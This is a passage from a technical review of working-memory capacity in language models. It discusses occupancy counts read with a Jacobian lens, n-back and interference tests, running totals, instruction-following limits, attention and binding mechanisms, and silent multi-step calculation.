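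Gong and colleagues tested five open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on 2,400 prompts that implied a concept of several tokens. The target was among the top ten on 36.6% of prompts with candidates from the J-lens, and on 54.5% with candidates from another single-token lens. The main problem was failing to propose the right candidate. When the researchers added the correct phrase to the candidates, it reached the top ten on 80% to 99% of prompts, depending on the model and lens. Many of these concepts were evidently present in the activations even when the full method did not find them.

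Counting tokens can underestimate or overestimate the number of concepts. "Black hole" and "black coffee" could both appear as "black", so two concepts might be counted as one. A single concept such as "contradiction between the statements", which the Concept Lens found when a model read an inconsistent puzzle, might activate several token vectors and be counted more than once. Finding a concept that researchers already know to look for is also much easier than listing every concept in an activation, so these success rates do not give a corrected figure for capacity.

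### How the count depends on the rule and the model

If many vectors make small contributions, a slight change in the cut-off can greatly change occupancy. For example, if the kth vector explains 1.5%/√k of an activation's squared length, a cut-off of 0.3% gives 25 active vectors, 0.25% gives 36, and 0.5% gives 9. The real contributions may decline differently, but their small average size makes similar sensitivity plausible.

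Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so a J-lens vector could beat an evenly scattered random direction merely by pointing where activations vary most. Random directions with the same uneven spread as the activations would be a stricter control. Gurnee and colleagues used such a control when they analysed sparse autoencoder features, but they describe the occupancy control only as random directions. Beating the control also does not make a vector meaningful. At some positions, the group could not interpret the highest-ranked tokens.

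For the lists, the group tried different rank cut-offs and found the same contrast between related and unrelated words. They also included words that never appeared in the prompt, to show how many would pass by chance. The contrast is therefore more reliable than the figures of six and one or two, because a looser cut-off can only increase the number of words counted as present.

The Anthropic group had not released code for measuring occupancy, so a second group devised its own method. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) studies models that pass their activations through the same layers several times. It counts a token as present if its vector is among the first 25 that gradient pursuit selects and has a weight of more than 5% of the activation's length. In the 4,096-dimensional example above, the best 25 random directions would all pass this test. The study defines occupancy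 as the number of places where a token is present, not the number of vectors in one activation. Its figure of 22.3 per layer for a model called Ouro, measured on a single prompt, therefore does not replicate the 25 in Claude.

Nobody yet knows how occupancy changes with a model's size. Nanda suspects that some of the more detailed findings, including those on capacity, have other explanations or do not hold in other models. Nanda's group repeated some of the experiments on Qwen, but not the occupancy measurement or the word lists.

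### Limits of the lens and limits of the model

An empty reading can mean that the lens has failed. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* initially used lenses for only some of the repetitions in Huginn, another model with repeated layers. When it added lenses for the rest, occupancy became nonzero at every depth and the same concepts were readable throughout, although the model had not changed. The near-zero occupancy in Claude's early layers could have a similar cause.

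A full reading doesn't measure the model's limit well either. If 25 vectors are active in a typical activation, the model used 25 for that text and might need more for a harder task. The count for unrelated words comes closer to measuring a limit, because it did not increase when more words were available. But the model had no reason to retain those words, and two unrelated concepts can appear at the same position when a prompt tells the model to think about both.

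To find a limit on the model itself, researchers would have to make it use several unrelated items in one step and increase the number until it failed. They could swap each item's vector in turn to check that the answer depended on all of them. If adding one more item stopped the model from using another, even with both still in the context, that would be evidence of limited working capacity. The test would count only items that affected the answer, so the number of visible tokens would matter much less.

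## Behavioural tests of how much models can keep track of

Researchers have adapted several memory tests from psychology for language models. They give a model more and more items, updates or rules to keep track of and measure how its accuracy changes. Unlike the word-list readings from the J-space, these tests require the model to use the information, and they work on models whose weights aren't public. Accuracy falls steeply in nearly all of these tests, but the causes differ, and few of the results can be interpreted as the number of items a model can keep track of.

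### The n-back task and task drift

In the n-back task, participants see a stream of items one at a time and say whether each matches the item n places earlier. People usually do much worse when n reaches 3. Gong, Wan and Wang (2024), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, gave the task to GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT in 2023. For each n from 1 to 3, they used 50 sequences of 24 letters, with 8 matches in each sequence.

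A model that never reported a match would be right two-thirds of the time, so they scored detection sensitivity instead of accuracy:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal distribution. A model that catches 69% of the matches and wrongly reports a match for 31% of the other letters has a d′ of about 1. Gong and colleagues defined a model's capacity as the n at which d′ drops to around 1. GPT-3.5 reached that point at n = 3, which they called strikingly similar to the human limit. A higher threshold would have given a lower capacity.

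The decline remained when the researchers gave the model feedback or asked it to think step by step. But the step-by-step prompt told the model to explain its reasoning after answering, so the explanation could not help it answer for that letter. GPT-4 did far better than GPT-3.5, but the researchers did not test GPT-4 beyond n = 3 because of the cost.

Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, objected that some models may have been doing a different task. They reused the same sequences but made each model name the letter it was comparing with the current one. These are the percentages of letters that the models named correctly:

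| Model | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 100% | 9% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 51% | 43% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 57% | 36% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 100% | 81% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 99% | 93% |

Qwen 1.5 14B nearly always named the previous letter, even on the 2-back and 3-back tasks, and ten rounds of short examples with corrections did not fix this. Gemma 2 27B began the 2-back task correctly, but by about halfway through, it named the previous letter more often than the right one. When Hu and Lewis replaced its early answers with 1-back errors, it became more likely to continue making them, apparently because it treated its earlier mistakes as examples to follow.

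A memory limit could still contribute to drift of this kind, since a model that finds 2-back retrieval difficult might make a few errors and then copy them. Hu and Lewis conclude only that poor understanding of the task explains at least part of the decline. But the results for Llama 3.1 70B do not fit a general limit of about three. The model named the letter 8 places back 75% of the time and the letter 10 places back 57% of the time. When the prompt included worked examples of every easier version, these figures rose to 80% and 72%.

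To do the 10-back task, a transformer only has to fetch one letter from the right place in its context, whereas a person has to hold the last ten letters in memory and update them continually. The 10-back result is therefore not evidence that the model has ten memory slots either.

### Old values that interfere with new ones

Proactive interference occurs when older information disrupts the recall of newer information. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) tested for it in language models using streams of updates. A simple example is a medical log that gives a patient's blood pressure as 120, then 128, then 125, followed by a question about the latest value. Their main experiment used 46 keys, each a category name such as "visual art". They gave each key between 3 and 400 values, shuffled the updates to different keys together, and asked the model for the last value of every key.

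Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates:

accuracy ≈ a − b log₂(updates per key)

Accuracy therefore fell by about the same number of percentage points each time the number of updates doubled. Going from 3 to 400 updates is about seven doublings, so a model that fell from 100% to zero would lose about 14 points per doubling. The pattern appeared in models with 0.6 billion to over 600 billion parameters. The largest models declined most slowly, while nearly all medium-sized ones reached zero by 400 updates. Among 30 open models, size predicted resistance to interference, but context window length did not.

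More updates also make the text longer. To separate the two effects, Wang and Sun kept the stream the same length and changed how many of the 46 keys the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost 100% accurate with two keys and less than 5% accurate with all 46, so text length cannot explain the difference. But this experiment varied the number of answers, not the number of old values per key. A model writes its answers one after another, so it could in principle look up each value separately, without holding all 46 at once.

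In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a more direct control. They repeatedly changed the value of one variable and added unrelated lines to keep prompts with few and many updates the same length. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect with no old values and got worse as their number increased. Of its 333 errors, 331 were old values of the right variable. GPT-4o and two models with about 70 billion parameters also made errors with 64 old values, but all three answered every prompt of the same length correctly when it contained no old values.

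The shape of the decline depends on how the updates are arranged. When Wang and Sun presented them in strict sequence instead of shuffling them, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a certain load and then dropped abruptly to almost zero.

Wang and Sun also made the values longer by joining several words. With ten words per value, every model scored below 40%, and with forty words, most were close to zero. Because accuracy declined in a similar way with more updates, more keys and longer values, they propose that all three draw on a single limited capacity. This inference is weak, because a longer answer gives a model more chances to make a mistake. A model with an independent 90% chance of getting each word right would get 35% of ten-word values and 1.5% of forty-word values completely right, even without a shared capacity.

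*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) provides further evidence against a single capacity. It compares proactive interference with retroactive interference, in which new information disrupts recall of the old. Proactive interference did more damage in all 39 models tested, the reverse of the usual human pattern. A model's resistance to one kind of interference was only weakly correlated with its resistance to the other.

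Misunderstanding does not explain the failures in Wang and Sun's test. When asked where the answer was, the models correctly placed it at the end of the stream, but they were no more accurate. Telling models to forget the earlier values barely helped. Accuracy improved more when the prompt included a fake exchange in which an assistant appeared to have already answered a question about the earlier updates. With this addition, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well on 150 updates as it normally did on 30 to 45. The old values were still in its context, so much of the difficulty must have come from how the model treated them.

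### Running totals

In the tests described so far, the correct answer appears in the prompt. *WMIP* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can work out a value that the prompt doesn't state. For example, Leo starts with 15 points, receives 2 from Carol, loses 2 and then loses 3, so he ends with 12. Each of the 60 main problems had three people and three, five or seven updates. Models could use at most 16 tokens to answer, which left almost no room for written working.

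The results below combine 18 models, including GPT-5.2 with its reasoning mode off:

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One arithmetic step | 84.9% |
| Latest colour, location or status after 3, 5 or 7 updates | 90.0% |
| Running total after 3, 5 or 7 updates | 31.7% |
| Running total after 100 updates | 0.8% |

The colour, location and status problems also had three people or objects to track, but each update replaced the old value instead of adding to it. Models had much more trouble combining several changes, so keeping track of three things was not the main difficulty. However, the two tasks also required different kinds of answer.

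Hou and colleagues then asked for one, two or four totals at once, with two changes to each. As a control, they redirected these changes to people the question did not ask about, so the correct answers were the starting values. Average accuracy was 29%, 25% and 23% when the totals changed, compared with 38%, 50% and 52% in the control. Most errors in the control came from answers that hit the length limit.

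GPT-5.2 made no mistakes in either version, even with four totals and 12 operations. But it answered only 21 of 140 problems correctly when asked for a single total after 10 to 100 updates. At least up to four totals, its performance depended much more on how many updates it had to combine than on how many totals it had to report.

The length limit makes some scores misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hit the limit on all 60 main problems and scored zero, but it got all 60 right with a limit of 512 tokens. Neither score shows what it can do without writing out its working, because the lower limit cut it off and the higher one gave it room to write out its steps. But the limit is not the main reason for the low average. Without the four models that hit it on most problems, average accuracy on the main problems would still be only 39%. When Hou and colleagues asked for written steps, the average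 for all 18 models rose to 88%.

The order of the updates does not affect the final total, so a model could either keep a running total or add up all the changes at the end. Hou and colleagues note that one cannot tell from the answers which method a model used. They also found that scores on running totals predicted results on a public test of software tool use no better than scores on single-step arithmetic did.

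### Adding instructions

Measuring how many instructions a model can follow is hard because instructions often affect one another. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) cites earlier work in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when asked to keep lines of code under 80 characters, succeeded 97% of the time, but only 2% of the time when it also had to follow five other style rules. The combined task may be harder regardless of how many rules the model can keep track of.

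Kutomanov therefore used rules that cannot conflict. The model had to copy a meaningless list of nouns, replacing one word with another wherever a rule such as "lake -> stone" applied. The study tested only GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, with up to 256 rules and 10,240 words of text. A program checked 642,430 replacements.

Kutomanov fitted an equation for the probability p that the model makes a replacement correctly. Apart from random differences between prompts, it is

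ln(p/(1 − p)) = 18.8 − T − S − 0.43 log₂ m − 0.041(r^0.74 − 1)

where m is the number of rules and r is the rule's place in the list. T is a penalty for long texts and for words late in the answer, and S is a penalty that grows with the share of different words that need replacing. Doubling the number of rules multiplies the odds of a correct replacement by about 0.65. S matters much more, since it reaches about 9.4 when every word needs replacing. With eight rules, the model made about half of the replacements correctly when the text contained only the eight words to be replaced, but nearly all of them when it contained 64 different words.

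The study puts GPT-4o mini's instruction capacity at about 37 or 38 rules at 95% accuracy, or 18 to 19 when every word needs replacing. Kutomanov acknowledges that accuracy does not fall to 95% at these list lengths. The calculation adds up the position penalties for all the rules in the list, although each replacement uses only one rule. According to the equation, even the last of 37 rules loses only about 2.8 of the initial 18.8, so the model would get far more than 95% right on a short text with few replacements. The capacity figure may be useful for comparing models, but it does not measure how many rules a model can hold.

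The model also lost its place in the text in a third of the prompts. This happened more often when the text was long or many words needed replacing, but it did not depend on the number of rules when the length and share of replaced words were the same.

Scores fall much more steeply on tests that require a model to follow every instruction. In an earlier experiment that Kutomanov reviews, GPT-4o followed a single instruction 94% of the time. When given ten, it followed each instruction 85% of the time, but it followed all ten in only 21% of its answers. This is close to the 20% (0.85^10) expected if the failures were independent.

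### The newest models

Newer models do better on some of these tests. Guo and colleagues asked models for the current value of a variable that had 256 old values. GPT-4o gave an old value on 32 of 36 prompts, even when it could reason briefly in writing, while GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly. This test is much easier than Wang and Sun's hardest condition, which had 46 keys with 400 updates each. On more realistic problems about purchases and schedules with changing requirements, four reasoning models chose the best action on 88 to 95 of 96 prompts.

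Recent models still often fail to track much longer and more complicated histories. Guo and colleagues wrote logs of 2,048 operations that moved items among 16 slots, then asked models what a particular slot contained. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, although Opus ran out of room on nine others. Both got all 40 right when shown the final state directly. Rare errors add up over so many steps, so these scores do not imply a small memory. If any error spoiled the answer, an error rate of about one in 1,400 operations would be enough to produce GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

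Newer models show less sign of progress when they answer without written working. On the running totals with 10 to 100 updates, GPT-5.2 gave only one more correct answer than the older GPT-4.1. With 50 or more updates, none of the 18 models got more than 2 of 20 right.

### What a fall in accuracy can show

A fall in accuracy under load has several possible causes, and the controls in these studies each address a different one:

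| Possible cause | Control | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The text is too long | Keep its length fixed and remove the competing items | GPT-4o made no errors once there were no old values |
| The model misunderstands the task | Make it name the item it is using | Qwen 1.5 14B was doing the 1-back task |
| The model cannot do a single step | Test that step separately | Models got 84.9% of single arithmetic steps right |
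| The model confuses similar items | Classify its errors | Qwen2.5-7B nearly always gave an old value of the right variable |
| The model lacks practice | Add examples or training | Examples raised Llama 3.1 70B's 10-back accuracy from 57% to 72% |

Lack of training is the hardest cause to rule out. Wang and Sun suggest that weak resistance to interference is inherent in transformers, but the results for GPT-5 show that at least some forms can be overcome. In *Learning to Forget*, Xie (2026) trained a gate that suppresses outdated information and reached 99.5% accuracy with five earlier updates and 97% with ten. The best alternative method scored 18% with two. Larger models can handle this few updates without a gate, so the result is weak evidence about what limits them. The gate also changed the model's design, so the improvement may not be due to training alone.

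None of these controls shows that a model has a small store. Consider two imaginary models that have to recall one of N items. Model A keeps eight items perfectly and loses the rest. Model B keeps all of them but sometimes picks the wrong one, and is eight times as likely to pick the right item as any particular wrong one. Their accuracy would be 8/N (for N of at least 8) and 8/(N + 7):

| Items | Model A: eight slots | Model B: everything stored, with confusion |
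|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 53% |
| 16 | 50% | 35% |
| 32 | 25% | 21% |
| 64 | 13% | 11% |
| 128 | 6% | 6% |

The two models' curves are almost indistinguishable at high loads, although only Model A has slots. They differ more at light loads, but both curves would change with different values for the number of slots or the strength of confusion. The step-like drop in Wang and Sun's sequential test looks more like a fixed limit, but it disappeared when they shuffled the updates.

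The kinds of error a model makes are more informative than the curve. A model that has lost an item should guess or leave it out, while one that has confused items should give one of the competing values. But a model that failed to store the latest update might also give an old value. To distinguish these cases, researchers need to check whether the right value is still present inside the model when it answers wrongly, as Guo and colleagues did for updated values and an October 2026 study did for the n-back task.

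## Why models confuse items they can still see

In the n-back and updating tests, every earlier item is still in the context when the model answers, and attention can read all of them. A wrong answer must therefore come from failing to find the right item or failing to use it. Recent n-back experiments mostly point to failures to use the item, but studies of how models keep track of people and objects show that models can also fail to find the right one.

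### Precision and interference

According to the precision account, models confuse items because attention doesn't focus narrowly enough on the right one. Attention converts each position's score into a weight with the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum. In the 2-back task, the target is the letter two places back, and the letter three places back is next to it. If that neighbour's score is only 0.5 lower than the target's, it gets 61% as much weight (e^−0.5), so attention mixes information from the wrong letter into its output.

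Gong and Zhang (2024), in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, trained very small transformers, with one layer and one attention head, on the n-back task. The models were more accurate when they gave more attention to the target. As n increased, attention became more spread out and accuracy fell, so Gong and Zhang proposed that this spread limits working memory. However, most models with a second layer or more heads were over 95% accurate at every n.

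According to the interference account, attention reaches the right item, but content from other items gets mixed in and corrupts the decision. Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, found that a varied set of pretrained models represent several items in an overlapping form and have to suppress the irrelevant ones, rather than simply copying the relevant item from the context. Suppressing information about the items' content improved performance. A two-layer transformer trained on such tasks solved them perfectly, so the architecture does not impose the limit.

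Both accounts predict that models will confuse the target with its neighbours, so the errors alone aren't enough to choose between them. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) examines the models' internal states when they make these errors.

### Attention during errors

Gong tested 15 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt contained three solved examples and a test sequence of 24 letters. It also showed the correct answers for all earlier letters, so a model's earlier mistakes could not affect its later answers.

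Each sequence included four lures. A lure is an earlier letter that matches the current one but is at the wrong distance. For example, in the 2-back task, the first b in the sequence b, k, d, b is a lure for the last b, because the letter two places back is k.

Median sensitivity (d′, which is 0 at chance) fell from 2.57 at 1-back to 0.91 at 4-back and 0.52 at 6-back. At 2-back, the typical model reported a match for 79% of lures next to the target, but for only 4% of other non-matches. Drift to an easier task explains little of the decline, since a different value of n fitted the answers better in only 14 of 90 combinations of model and n, all in small models at 4-back or above.

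To find the attention heads that do the task, Gong ran each model on two sequences that differed only in the target letter, which changed the correct answer. Gong then copied one head's output at a time from the first run into the second and measured how much of the first answer this restored. At 2-back, the best single head restored between 16% and 73%, depending on the model.

Gong then checked where the five most important heads attended when a model missed a true match. At 2-back, they attended more to a neighbouring item than to the target in a median of only 16% of misses. In 41%, they attended to the target but their output already pointed to the wrong answer. In 43%, their output pointed to the right answer but later layers lost it. At 3-back and 4-back, attention was off the target in only 7% and 8% of misses.

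This is weaker evidence against the precision account than it seems. The heads respond to repeated letters, and on a true match the repeated letter is by definition at the target, so a head could attend to the target without any information about distance. When a model incorrectly reported a match on a lure, attention favoured a neighbouring item, usually the lure itself, in 91% to 96% of cases.

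The largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, is also an exception. Its attention was off the target in 68% of misses at 2-back and 51% at 3-back. Other heads may have attended to the target, since the five that Gong examined matter less in this model, but the attention results still come mainly from smaller models.

The better evidence comes from a linear probe that Gong trained to distinguish true matches from lures using the activation at the current letter. Gong scored it by the probability that it ranks a random match above a random lure, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. These are the medians across models:

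| | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own preference for "match" | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Probe at the best layer | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Share of the model's lure errors that the probe classified correctly | 95% | 86% |

The models had therefore computed whether the repeated letter was at the right distance, but their answers hardly reflected it. The result was less clear in the GPT-2 family at 3-back, where the probe classified only 53% to 69% of lure errors correctly. A probe also can't show whether the model's later layers can use the information, so Gong altered the models directly.

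### Sharpening attention and removing other letters

If the errors occurred because attention was spread too widely, concentrating it should reduce them. Gong concentrated attention in the three most important heads by dividing their attention scores by 0.67 before the softmax.

If other letters interfered, weakening them should help instead. Gong first averaged the activations for each of the 20 letters and subtracted the overall mean. The 20 resulting vectors sum to zero, so they span at most 19 dimensions. This number follows from the size of the alphabet in the test and is not an estimate of the models' capacity. For every earlier letter except the target, Gong then removed half of the activation's component in this subspace:

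h′ = h − ½P(h − μ)

Here h is the activation, μ is the mean and P is the projection onto the 19 dimensions. Gong applied this at every layer. It keeps all the items in their places, but makes it harder for the model to tell which letter each of the others was.

The table gives the median change in sensitivity. Most rows cover 43 combinations of model and n, from 2-back to 4-back:

| Change to the model | Change in d′ |
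|---|---|
| Sharpen the three most important heads | +0.05 |
| Remove half of the other letters' content | +0.60 |
| Remove all of the other letters' content | +0.46 |
| Remove half of the content in 19 random dimensions | −0.03 |
| Remove the target's content instead (2-back and 3-back only) | −1.54 |
| Replace the output of the ten most important heads with its average | −0.93 |

Removing half of the other letters' content helped in 42 of the 43 cases. At 2-back and 3-back, it cut the median false-alarm rate from 23% to 9%, while the hit rate barely changed. Larger models tended to benefit more. Qwen2.5-14B's 3-back score rose from 1.60 to 3.38, above its normal 2-back score of 2.42. Gong also repeated Xiong and colleagues' intervention, which removes a single direction, and found a median gain of only 0.11.

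A simple formula shows why the two main changes differ so much. Suppose that the model's decision depends on a weighted sum of its activation's coordinates. Its sensitivity is then

d′ = (s + β) / √(σ_D² + σ_z²)

where s is the difference that the target makes between matches and non-matches, and β is the difference that the other letters make. Lures make β negative, because they push non-matches towards "match". The other letters also add variance σ_D², and everything else adds variance σ_z². Removing a fraction α of the other letters' content gives

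d′(α) = (s + (1 − α)β) / √((1 − α)²σ_D² + σ_z²)

For example, if s = 2, β = −0.5, σ_D² = 1 and σ_z² = 0.5, then d′ is 1.22. Removing half of the other letters' content raises it to 2.02. Sharpening a few heads can remove only the content those heads bring in. If that were 5% of the total, d′ would rise only to 1.29. The formula also predicts that removing all of the other letters' content should work best, but it did not, and Gong's analysis does not explain why.

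The intervention can only serve as a test, not a remedy, because the researcher has to know which letter is the target. Blurring every other letter also marks the target for the model. Because Gong changed the activations at every layer, the blurring affects both where attention goes and what it retrieves. For example, a head that responds to repeated letters attends less to a blurred lure. Sharpening could not fix such a head, because it would only concentrate more attention on the lure.

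The results are therefore strong evidence against diffuse attention as the main problem, but they do not fully distinguish choosing the wrong letter from misreading the right one. Researchers could separate the two by holding the attention weights fixed and blurring only the content that attention copies.

Gong's models are also small by current standards, and the newest date from 2024. There is some evidence that larger models have similar trouble. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* tested 15 frontier models on repeating digits. They were nearly perfect at repeating them in the original order, but their performance collapsed when they had to reverse the order. The digits were in the context both times, so storage was not the difficulty, though the result does not show that interference was the cause.

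### When attention is the limit

The precision account works better for the kind of one-layer transformer that Gong and Zhang studied. Gong trained 300 of these models without a residual stream or an MLP, and their sensitivity fell from 2.67 at 1-back to 2.15 at 6-back.

Such a model can't compare two letters after attention has combined them. Suppose attention always gives weight α to the current letter and weight β to the target, and each letter x adds an amount u(x) to the decision. The totals for the two matches, "b b" and "k k", add up to (α + β)(u(b) + u(k)). The totals for the two non-matches, "b k" and "k b", add up to the same number, so no threshold can have both matches above it and both non-matches below it.

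The model has to make the comparison in the attention weights, where more weight on one position leaves less for the others. To guarantee the target 90% of the weight against 23 other letters, its score must exceed each of theirs by ln(23 × 9), or about 5.3. Replacing softmax with a function that does not impose this trade-off improved the models and flattened their decline.

Even here, the precision account is only partly right. It predicts that attention will separate neighbouring positions less well as n increases, and that models with poorer separation will mistake more lures for matches. Gong found neither pattern. Sharpening the trained models' attention also worsened their performance at every n from 1 to 5. The decline seems to depend more on how attention responds to matching letters.

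Adding a second layer and a residual stream removed the decline. The first layer can copy the letter from n places back into the current position, and the second can compare the two letters there. When the position encoding could single out a particular distance, the two-layer models reached a d′ of 4.5 to 7.8 at all values of n. The pretrained models in the study have 6 to 48 layers, so they have enough depth for this solution. They may have failed to learn it because ordinary text rarely requires it.

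### How models bind attributes to entities

In the n-back task, a model has to connect each letter with its place in the sequence. It faces a similar problem, called binding, whenever ordinary text describes several people or objects. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) used short passages saying that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To say where Bob lives, a model has to connect him with Thailand, not France.

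They found that models add matching tags, which they call binding IDs, to the activations for things that belong together:

activation at "Alice" = vector for Alice + first name tag

activation at "France" = vector for France + first country tag

Bob and Thailand get the second pair of tags. In LLaMA-30B, swapping the two name tags reduced accuracy from at least 99% to 1% or less, because the model now connected each person with the other's country. Swapping the country tags as well restored accuracy. Random vectors of the same length had no effect.

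The tags occupy a continuous subspace. When Feng and Steinhardt moved two tags close together, the model confused the two tagged people, but it reliably distinguished tags that were far apart. If a model had to fit many tags into a small region, it could confuse items even though each item's content was clear.

*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) found that the order in which items appear largely determines these tags. The researchers gave Llama 2 7B lists of seven boxes and their contents. In one list, Box Z came first and held coffee, the second box held a stone and the third held a map. In the middle layers, one direction in the activations tracked each box's place in the list. Moving the activation for Box Z one step along this direction made the model answer "stone", and moving it two steps made it answer "map". Some steps skipped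 an object or gave the same one twice, as one would expect if each place covers a range of values.

Position becomes an unreliable guide in longer lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, using lists of up to 20 groups such as "Ann loves pie". They copied the activation at the last token from one prompt into another, and chose the prompts so that three possible retrieval methods would give different answers:

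- The positional method finds the group by its place in the list.
- The lexical method uses the word in the question to find the word that goes with it.
- The reflexive method follows a pointer that leads directly to the answer.

In Gemma 2 2B, position determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the other answers came from nearby groups. The lexical and reflexive methods were much more precise and compensated for much of this imprecision. A formula that combined all three methods predicted the model's output probabilities with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula that used only the exact position scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating all groups as equally likely.

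These results support a version of the precision account, since a blurred position signal makes an item harder to find. But the blur is already in the activation that attention uses to search, so sharpening attention would not necessarily correct it. So each account can be right about different tasks, or about different steps of one task.

### Information that a model does not use

In Gong's experiment, the activations contained information that hardly affected the answer. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) found a similar gap in Qwen3-32B. They gave the model descriptions of eight characters, each with one of 15 traits, and trained probes on the activations at the ends of sentences. The probes could read the current character's trait almost perfectly, and usually the previous character's trait too. The probes for the current and previous characters used almost unrelated directions,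 with a correlation of 0.11 between their weights.

The model used the previous character's directions to answer questions about how two characters relate, such as who came after Alice. It did not use them to answer whether anyone in the story was tall, even though probes could decode the answer from them. The directions were normally unnecessary for that question because attention could find the trait where the text first described it.

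The limitation matters when a sentence forces two facts into one position. In "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food", the word "food" completes both the fact about Alice and the fact about Bob. Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o did poorly on questions about such sentences, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered them correctly, so newer models evidently have some way around the problem. Overlap between the two facts is unlikely to explain the older models' failures if those models store the facts in separate directions, as Qwen3-32B does.

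### When objects move

Binding is harder when the facts change. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of objects in seven boxes, followed by instructions to add, remove or move some of them, and then asked what one box contained.

Tang and colleagues found no sign that CodeLlama-13B updates a representation of all the boxes as it reads. At the last token of the question, probes for the location of each object mentioned in the prompt were right less than 30% of the time, while probes for whether an object was in the queried box were right nearly 90% of the time. The layers at that position also did not work through the changes in order. The model seems to gather the relevant facts from the context all at once, only after reading the question.

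This method causes a specific kind of confusion. When an instruction removes an object, the model adds a "removed" tag to the object's activation, and this makes the object a less likely answer for every box. In the original test this causes no errors, because no two boxes contain the same object. Tang and colleagues therefore predicted that the models would fail in three new situations, and measured how often they wrongly left the object out:

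| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach from Box 1 and then puts it in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag brought the object back in 59% to 74% of the failures in the first two situations, but worked less often in the third, where the order of the instructions also matters. The errors come from a tag that records that an object is gone but not which box it left, rather than from holding too many items.

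### Whether shared dimensions cause the confusion

Wang and Sun attribute proactive interference to a finite representational capacity. Many items could share a few dimensions and become hard to tell apart. Some of the best evidence for this comes from models that process images. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024) reports that accuracy was very high for scenes with up to five objects and dropped sharply at six or more. Accuracy was also lower when the objects shared more features.

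*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) traces such errors in Qwen2.5-VL-7B to the way the model represents combinations. The model builds its representation of a red square from a part for "red" and a part for "square", so it overlaps with those of a red circle and a blue square, and attention confuses them. A separate direction for every combination would avoid this, but ten colours and ten shapes would then need 100 directions, rather than the 20 needed to represent each colour and shape separately.

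Representations can overlap even when a model has plenty of dimensions, however. A lure in the n-back task is the same letter as the current one, so the two would coincide in the letter subspace however many dimensions it had. To distinguish them, a model needs to combine letter with position. Separate directions for 20 letters at each of the last six places would take 120 dimensions, and the smallest model Gong tested has 512. The low rate of false alarms for other non-matches, 4% at 2-back, also suggests that the representations of different letters rarely interfere with one another at this load.

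Sharing dimensions does not always cause errors. Tang and colleagues found that CodeLlama can retrieve both objects from the original list and objects that the text adds later, even though it uses the same subspaces for both. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) trained single attention heads to find an item by matching two properties. When the properties together needed more dimensions than the head had, the head stored them in superposition. Accuracy was still 99% for properties made of on-or-off values. It fell to about 85% only for continuous properties in the smallest heads, which had eight dimensions.

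Gong's experiments with recurrent networks show a clearer effect of vector size. These networks carry everything forward in one vector and cannot look back at the text. One type, the LSTM, solved the n-back task at every n with 512 dimensions, but with 32 its sensitivity fell from 8.2 at 1-back to 1.8 at 6-back. The performance of another type, the LRU, barely declined even with 32 dimensions, so the number of dimensions was not the only factor.

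Researchers could test whether crowding causes confusion in transformers by training otherwise identical models in which information about the items must pass through 5, 20 or 80 shared dimensions. If crowding is the cause, errors should increase with the number of items and decrease with the number of dimensions, even when no item repeats. The models should also most often confuse the items whose vectors overlap most.

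In existing models, researchers could move the other items' content into unused directions instead of deleting it. They would then have to check that the model could still report those items when asked. If it could, and it also made fewer errors about the target, the overlap would have caused those errors, not the mere presence of the other items.

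## What a model can work out silently, and what writing adds

A model that holds several items in its activations may still fail to combine them, because combining takes layers. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, and a chain of silent steps can need more than that.

### One calculation, layer by layer

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it answered correctly with 49. Done in the usual order, the calculation produces 21, then 42, then 49. The group tracked how highly the J-lens ranked each number at the last position of the prompt. None of them appeared in the first third of the network. All three then rose through the ranking together, but they reached the top in the order of the calculation: 21 at about layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49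 only in the final layers. (As before, layer numbers are percentages of depth.)

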